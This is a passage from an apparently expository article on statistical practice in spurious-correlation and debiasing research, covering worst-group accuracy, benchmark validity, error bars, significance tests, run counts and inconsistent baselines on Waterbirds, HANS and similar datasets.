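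With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. For the uncorrected model on one version of the tissue data, this average was 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set. Delzer and Bender also replaced the true group labels with labels inferred from heatmaps of what the model responds to. Group DRO then did about 3 points better on each of two datasets, which is unlikely to be a benefit of worse labels. They attribute such changes to unreliable selection. They could not infer usable labels for four of the nine versions.

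Differences of a few points between the corrected models could therefore come from selection, and with only one starting model per dataset, the variation between seeds was not measured. Larger gaps are more reliable evidence. On the symmetric version of the artificial squares, for example, average accuracy over the four groups was 94.5% with CFKD and 51.1% for the uncorrected model.

### Worst-group accuracy and precision

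Ranking models by worst-group accuracy can favor models that are worse in other ways. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative linear relation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 60 of them and clears 95% of the healthy patients, raising 45 false alarms. Its worst-class accuracy is 60%, and 57% of its alarms are correct. Another model detects 85 of the ill patients and clears 85% of the healthy ones, raising 135 false alarms. Its worst-class accuracy is 85%, but only 39% of its alarms are correct. A worst-group ranking would put the second model far ahead, but a hospital that follows up each alarm with an invasive test might prefer the first.

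Published CelebA results show a similar pattern. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, deep feature reweighting raises worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 87.0% and lowers average accuracy from 95.6% to 92.6%. The drop in average accuracy means about 600 more errors on the 19,962 test images. If the method recognizes at least as many blond people as before, it must wrongly label at least that many more people as blond, in a test set with roughly 3,000 blond people.

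### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

A shared protocol gives every method the same network, tuning budget and selection rule, so differences in scores are no longer due to unequal effort. The ranking of methods still depends on the dataset. Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the main kind of imbalance and measured the effect of retraining the classifier on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a shortcut and by 11.9 points where it was unequal class sizes. It did not change where some attributes were rare, and it fell by 0.4 points where the test data had attributes absent from training. An average over all the datasets therefore depends on how many of each kind the benchmark includes.

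Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared how methods ranked on different datasets in SubpopBench's published results. The rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and the rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs in 60 classes and six contexts, disagreed. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

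However, that reversal is not stable. In the SubpopBench results without any group labels, deep feature reweighting scores highest on both datasets, at 89.0% and 38.0%. NICO++ is also a noisy test of the worst group. Its 60 classes and six contexts form up to 360 groups, with about 49 test images each on average, and the score is the lowest accuracy of any group. Some methods score exactly 25.0% or 33.3% with no spread between runs, which suggests that the worst group has only a few images.

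Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks where the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty. They measure that difficulty by comparing a standard model with one trained with more weight on small groups:

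*K* = log [ *P*(correct labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / *P*(correct labels of the worst group | standard model) ]

A high *K* means that reweighting helps the worst group a lot, so the shortcut is probably a major cause of the errors. In a check of the measure on Waterbirds, strengthening the link between background and label raised *K*, and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it.

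| Benchmark | *K* | Spread between groups, standard training | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| MNLI, negation | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG, backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

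Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three criteria and that MNLI fails the last. The case against ImageNetBG is strong, because standard training does about equally well on all its groups. The case is weaker for MNLI, because they compare it mostly with image benchmarks, yet they say elsewhere that *K* depends on the model and cannot be compared between image and text networks. Some of Waterbirds' high agreement score comes from Citybirds, a copy of it that they made with urban and rural backgrounds and that has the same *K*.

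For a user with a new dataset, they recommend calculating its *K*, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, and it matched or beat the alternatives on five. Its average worst-group accuracy over the eight was 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for the method that did best on average across the valid benchmarks and 71.5% for the method that did best on average across all the benchmarks. The differences are small, and the shortfall comes from one dataset, MetaShift. Calculating *K* requires group labels for the new dataset, and a user who has those could try several methods on it and compare their worst-group accuracy directly.

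## Comparing methods with means, deviations and tests

Many of the gaps between methods in these benchmarks are only a few points, and runs of a single method can differ by as much. If a published table gives each method's mean score, the spread between its runs and the number of runs, a reader can estimate whether a gap would persist if the researchers retrained every model.

### What a figure such as 69.2 ± 2.6 can mean

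Utama and colleagues give product of experts a HANS score of 69.2 ± 2.6 over five runs. The number after ± in such a table can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. For *n* scores *x₁*, …, *xₙ* with mean *x̄*, the formulas are:

- standard deviation: *s* = √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1)]
- standard error: *s* / √*n*
- 95% confidence interval: *x̄* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

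The multiplier *t* is larger for fewer runs because they give a rougher estimate of the spread. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

The standard deviation describes how far single runs fall from the mean, and extra runs do not shrink it. The standard error describes how far the mean of *n* runs is likely to fall from the mean of infinitely many, and quadrupling the number of runs halves it. The standard deviation is more useful to someone who will train and deploy one model, while comparing the average performance of two methods requires the standard error. With five runs, the three possible meanings of "± 2.6" imply very different amounts of variation.

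| If 2.6 is the… | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard deviation | 2.6 | 1.2 | ± 3.2 |
| standard error | 5.8 | 2.6 | ± 7.2 |
| half-width of a 95% interval | 2.1 | 0.9 | ± 2.6 |

Utama and colleagues state that they report standard deviations, so the first row applies and the interval runs from 66.0 to 72.4. A smaller ambiguity remains because some software divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1, which makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of 1.12 for five runs and 1.22 for three.

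The ± symbol can change its meaning within one row of a table. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on six versions of Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which the background is the shortcut. The result on the first version is 82.7 ± 2.0, where the ± is the deviation between runs. The last column gives the average over all six as 82.9 ± 2.7, where the ± is the deviation between versions. More runs would make that average more precise but would not bring the 2.7 down to zero, because some versions are harder than others.

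Overlap between error bars is a poor test of statistical significance when the bars show standard deviations. On HANS, the bars for product of experts (66.6 to 71.8) and learned-mixin (62.5 to 67.3) overlap, yet the difference between their means is significant at the 5% level. Bars can also fail to overlap when the difference is not significant. With three runs per method and equal deviations, bars that just touch correspond to a *t* statistic of 2.45, below the 2.78 required for significance, so bars with a small gap between them can also fall short.

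### Testing the HANS scores

Welch's method compares two means without assuming that the methods are equally variable. This suits debiasing because debiased models often vary more than standard ones. The calculation below compares learned-mixin (64.9 ± 2.4) with standard BERT (61.1 ± 1.1), with five runs each.

1. The difference between the means is 64.9 − 61.1 = 3.8 points.
2. Each squared deviation divided by the number of runs gives 2.4²/5 = 1.152 and 1.1²/5 = 0.242.
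3. The standard error of the difference is √(1.152 + 0.242) = 1.18 points.
4. The effective number of degrees of freedom, which determines *t*, is (1.152 + 0.242)² / (1.152²/4 + 0.242²/4) = 5.6.
5. For 5.6 degrees of freedom *t* is about 2.49, so the 95% interval is 3.8 ± 2.49 × 1.18, or 3.8 ± 2.9.

Learned-mixin's gain is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from less than one point to nearly seven. The other comparisons use the same steps. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods had the same true mean.

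| HANS accuracy, five runs each | Difference | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularization over BERT | 8.0 | 6.3 to 9.7 | below 0.001 |
| Product of experts over BERT | 8.1 | 4.9 to 11.3 | 0.001 |
| Confidence regularization over learned-mixin | 4.2 | 1.2 to 7.2 | 0.013 |
| Learned-mixin over BERT | 3.8 | 0.9 to 6.7 | 0.020 |
| Product of experts over learned-mixin | 4.3 | 0.6 to 8.0 | 0.026 |
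| Product of experts over confidence regularization | 0.1 | −3.1 to 3.3 | 0.94 |

The last row does not show whether the two methods differ, since either could be ahead by three points. Product of experts also looks less stable, with a standard deviation of 2.6 against 1.2, but five runs are too few to establish this. The ratio of the two variances is 4.7, and with five runs each it would have to exceed 9.6 to be significant.

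ID accuracy is much easier to compare because it varies little between runs. When Utama and colleagues trained product of experts against hypothesis words that predict the label, its accuracy on the matched MNLI development set was 83.5 ± 0.4, against 84.3 ± 0.3 for BERT. The difference is −0.8 ± 0.5, so five runs are enough to detect a loss of less than a point. On HANS, a four-point gap measured over five runs is uncertain by about three points either way. A paper with few runs can therefore show a debiasing method's loss in ID accuracy much more reliably than its gain on shifted data.

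Some researchers instead run a significance test over the test examples, which compares two trained models rather than the methods that produced them. HANS has 30,000 pairs, so if a model's errors on different pairs are independent, the difference between two accuracies near 61% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Two BERT runs that score 61.1% and 62.2% would then differ with *p* of about 0.006, even though both were trained the same way. In 2017, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych found that changing only the seed produced statistically significant differences between models that label words in text. They recommended comparing distributions of scores rather than single scores.

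Repeated runs, in turn, do not measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test examples. Each version of FEVER-Symmetric has only 712 pairs, so a single model's accuracy of about 60% has a sampling error of 1.8 points, and training with more seeds does not reduce this error.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher can estimate before training how many runs will reveal a gain of a given size. For a true difference δ between two methods with the same standard deviation σ, the number of runs per method is approximately

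*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, the probability that the test detects a real difference of this size. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about what Utama and colleagues found for product of experts and learned-mixin on HANS, detecting a 3-point difference takes 15.7 × 6.25 / 9, or about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 98. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small. An exact calculation for the 3-point difference gives 12.

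The number of runs needed to detect a difference between methods grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the parts of a test set where accuracy varies most between runs need many more runs. Among the 100 BERT runs, accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs that are not entailments had a standard deviation of 12 points. At that spread, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 23 runs per method, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 250.

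Researchers can also use the formula to see what a finished study could have detected. With a deviation of 2.5 points, five runs per method give 80% power only for differences of about 5 points or more, and three runs only for differences of nearly 8 or more. A study this small also overstates the gains it detects. If the true gain is 2 points, five runs per method will yield a significant result about one time in five, and only when the measured gain is above roughly 3.7 points, which is at least 1.7 points or so too high.

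If two methods differ in spread, each should get runs in proportion to its standard deviation. With ten runs, giving three to standard BERT and seven to product of experts yields a standard error of 1.17 points for the difference, compared with 1.26 for an even split. This small improvement requires no extra runs.

### When the mean describes no run

All of these calculations rely on the mean, which is not a sensible summary of the two-cluster results described earlier. For those results, the standard deviation mostly reflects the share of runs that landed in each cluster, and a handful of runs gives a poor estimate of that share.

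Suppose again that good runs score 45% and bad runs 10%, and that 30% of standard runs and 60% of debiased runs are good. With five runs per method, the debiased method would have no more good runs than the standard one in about a quarter of comparisons. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 40 runs per method. Five runs that all land in one cluster are even more misleading, because their standard deviation is close to zero and the comparison looks very precise. With standard training, all five runs would be bad about one time in six.

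A small standard deviation over a few runs is weak evidence that a method is stable. It helps to report the share of runs above a useful threshold along with the mean.

### Repeating the search as well as the seed

As noted earlier, the deviation between runs of one chosen setting leaves out the luck of the hyperparameter search.

If the search contributes a standard deviation σ_h to the final score and the seed contributes σ_s, the mean of *n* runs with different seeds after one search has a standard error of √(σ_h² + σ_s²/*n*). Extra seeds shrink only the second term. The table uses invented values of 2 points for σ_h and 2.5 points for σ_s.

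| Procedure | True standard error | Standard error from the deviation between final runs |
|---|---|---|
| One search, 5 final runs | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| One search, 20 final runs | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 searches, 1 final run each | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Five full repetitions of the search are more informative than 20 seeds, and only they give an error bar that includes the variation from the search itself. They also take more compute. With 16 settings per search, the first procedure takes 21 trainings, the second 36 and the third 85. The DomainBed paper repeated its full search three times. In 2021, Xavier Bouthillier and colleagues proposed approximating full repetitions with less compute by varying as many sources of randomness as possible from run to run, instead of holding all but one fixed.

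A researcher who has already tried 50 settings can also simulate repeated searches without more training. They draw 16 of the 50 at random, apply the selection rule, record the test score of the selected setting and repeat this many times. The spread of the recorded scores estimates how much the result of a 16-setting search varies by chance, though it will be somewhat too small because the draws share settings.

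Other components can stay fixed across runs unnoticed. Utama and colleagues trained all three debiasing methods with the same bias-only model. If the five runs of each method also shared that model, their standard deviation excludes any variation that retraining it would cause.

### What pairing runs can add

Researchers can sometimes reduce the noise by pairing runs, so that run 1 of the new method shares its data order, data split or pretrained weights with run 1 of the baseline, and then analyzing the differences within pairs. Anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out in the difference. If the paired scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

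For product of experts and confidence regularization, five pairs with a correlation of 0.9 would narrow the interval on HANS from ± 3.2 to ± 2.0 points. A correlation of 0.5 would give ± 2.8, and no correlation would give ± 3.6, which is wider than without pairing. Pairing can widen the interval because five pairs supply only five differences from which to estimate the spread. Here it helps only if the correlation exceeds about 0.26.

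Reusing a seed number does not guarantee such a correlation. Two methods with different losses soon produce different weights, even if they see the examples in the same order. Sharing pretrained weights is more promising, since both Sellam and colleagues and Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed accounts for much of the variation on some tests. A researcher could take ten pretrained models, fine-tune each with both methods and compare the results within each model. This would also show whether the gain depends on one particular set of weights.

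### Many methods, many datasets

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level still comes out significant one time in twenty on average. Six independent tests have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and twenty have a 64% chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the six HANS comparisons the threshold becomes 0.0083, and only the gains of confidence regularization and product of experts over BERT remain significant. Learned-mixin's gain has *p* = 0.020, so it is no longer significant.

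A researcher who planned only the comparison between learned-mixin and BERT would not need the correction. But readers seldom know which comparisons the researchers planned, and they cannot tell how many variants were left out of the table.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, SCER, with 19 others on six datasets. SCER adds a term to group DRO that steers the classifier away from features that differ between groups of the same class, such as the background behind a waterbird. It has the highest mean worst-group accuracy on five datasets and ties for the highest on CelebA. On those five, the paper uses Welch's method to compare SCER with its closest rival, with three runs of each.

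| Dataset | SCER | Closest rival | Difference, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.2 ± 0.2 | Deep feature reweighting, 91.0 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.6 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 86.7 ± 0.8 | MMD, which aligns features between groups, 85.9 ± 0.7 | 0.8 ± 1.7 |
| Colored digits, 80% correlation | 73.6 ± 0.2 | Reweighting, 73.4 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| CivilComments | 74.0 ± 1.0 | LISA, which blends examples from different groups, 73.7 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 2.3 |
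| MNLI | 76.8 ± 0.5 | Group DRO, 76.0 ± 0.7 | 0.8 ± 1.4 |

Every interval includes zero. This is a severe test, because the competing method in each row is the best of 19 on that dataset. That method changes from row to row, and only SCER stays close to the top throughout, so its consistency is better evidence for it than any single lead. SCER's clearest gain comes where the shortcut is strongest. When color agrees with the label in 99% of the training digits, SCER scores 56.0 ± 2.2 and group DRO, on which it builds, scores 38.7 ± 0.8, a difference of 17.3 ± 4.8.

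Averaging over datasets can produce a tie or a win that most of the individual datasets don't show. The method in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shifts a trained network's features toward an estimate of each class's unbiased average and retrains the classifier, without group labels. It averages 82.01% worst-group accuracy over four datasets, and group DRO averages 81.98%. Group DRO is ahead by 0.3, 4.6 and 4.6 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, and behind by 9.6 on CivilComments. The tie therefore depends on including CivilComments.

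### What five recent papers report

The table compares how five papers from 2025 and 2026 report their results. The papers are examples rather than a representative sample, so they do not show how common each practice is.

| Paper | Runs and spread | How the reported model is chosen | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Standard deviation over three seeds | One random search, then the best worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy, not ID on Waterbirds |
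| Li and colleagues, *Let Samples Speak* | Standard deviation over ten seeds | Last epoch | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, *DBR* | Single scores, with no number of runs | No checkpoint rule stated | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Standard deviation | Training stops at the best validation worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy, not ID on Waterbirds |
| Garg and colleagues | ± figures; the analysis of how examples reach each branch uses the standard deviation over five seeds | Hyperparameters with the best pseudo worst-group accuracy | Yes on Waterbirds |

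The last column is hard to interpret because "average accuracy" has two meanings on Waterbirds. For standard training, Garg and colleagues list 97.3%, which weights the groups by their training proportions, while Park and colleagues list 84.1%. A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of images if the groups appeared in their training proportions, so 84.1% must be a plain average over the more balanced test set. That average already reflects much of the shift, so a debiasing method can raise it while losing ID accuracy.

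Liu and colleagues do especially well on a version of Waterbirds where every training bird appears on its usual background. Their method raises average accuracy there from 74.8% to 85.0%, but we can infer little from this gain about how much accuracy the method loses on ordinary data. *Let Samples Speak* reports such a loss for its own method on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rises from 47.2% to 84.3% and ID accuracy falls from 95.6% to 88.7%.

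A reported deviation may be in different units from its mean. *Let Samples Speak* gives its Waterbirds result over ten seeds as 91.12 ± 0.0063. One test image changes the accuracy of any Waterbirds group by at least 0.04 points, so a deviation of 0.0063 points is hardly possible. The deviation is presumably a fraction, equal to 0.63 points.

*DBR* reports no standard deviations, so a reader has to estimate them from other work. Its divergence-based method scores 68.6% on HANS, against 62.4% for BERT. If each score comes from a single run, and the deviations resemble those that Utama and colleagues found (1.1 points for BERT and about 2.5 for a debiased model), the gain is 6.2 ± 5.4 points (95% interval). It is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Smaller differences in the paper are almost no evidence of improvement. *DBR* also tests leaving common, uninformative words unmasked,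 and describes the result as better because HANS accuracy rose from 68.6% to 68.9% and one FEVER-Symmetric score rose from 59.2% to 59.4%. At a deviation of 1.2 points, confirming a 0.3-point gain on HANS would take about 250 runs per version. The FEVER-Symmetric gain amounts to one or two of the 712 pairs.

Baselines cause a larger problem than missing error bars. Four of the five papers list worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the same standard methods.

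| Waterbirds worst group (%) | Park and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | *Let Samples Speak* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 63.3 ± 1.6 | 72.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.0 ± 0.3 | 86.4 ± 1.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 91.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 89.7 ± 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.9 |
| The paper's own method | 91.2 ± 0.2 | 84.4 ± 2.3 | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 91.1 |

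Reported results for group DRO range from 78.6% to 91.4%, a spread about ten times the deviation between seeds in any one paper. Some of these figures come from the papers' own experiments and others from earlier publications, with different tuning and selection rules. SCER leads group DRO by 12.6 points in the main comparison by Park and colleagues, who take that baseline from SubpopBench. They also compare SCER with a version of group DRO that stops training early, using that version's settings, and there the lead is 1.0 point (91.7 ± 0.1 against 90.7 ± 0.6). Running SCER with more seeds would not have revealed how much the lead shrinks, because the difference comes from the baseline.

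Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the high Waterbirds scores reflect overfitting to the benchmark. They trained and tested a standard model on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and its worst-group accuracy was 85.6 ± 0.4%. Several methods that use the full images score higher. That is a reason for caution, but 85.6% is not an upper limit, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images and a method that balances the classes can improve on standard training even without misleading backgrounds.

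### What a reader needs to judge a gain

The most useful addition to a results table would be the individual scores. For each run, a paper should give ID and OOD accuracy from the same checkpoint, with ID accuracy in the proportions of the training data. Twenty runs give forty numbers, which fit in an appendix. Readers can then compute any interval, see clusters, and check whether the runs with high OOD accuracy also lost ID accuracy. If there is room only for a summary, it should state the number of runs and what the ± stands for.

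The paper also has to state the rule used to select the reported checkpoints, the data used for selection, how many settings the researchers tried for the baseline and for the new method, and whether they repeated the search or only the final training. The baseline should use the same code and tuning budget as the new method. If researchers copy a score from another publication, they should mark it and give that publication's selection rule.

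For the main claim, the difference and its interval are more informative than bold type. "Product of experts gained 8.1 points on HANS (95% interval 4.9 to 11.3, five runs each)" lets a reader weigh the gain against the loss on MNLI, if the loss also has an interval. Researchers should name the main comparison before they train the models and state how many others they made. If they claim that a method keeps its ID accuracy, they should state the largest loss they consider negligible and show that the interval excludes anything larger, because a nonsignificant difference may only mean that they trained too few models.
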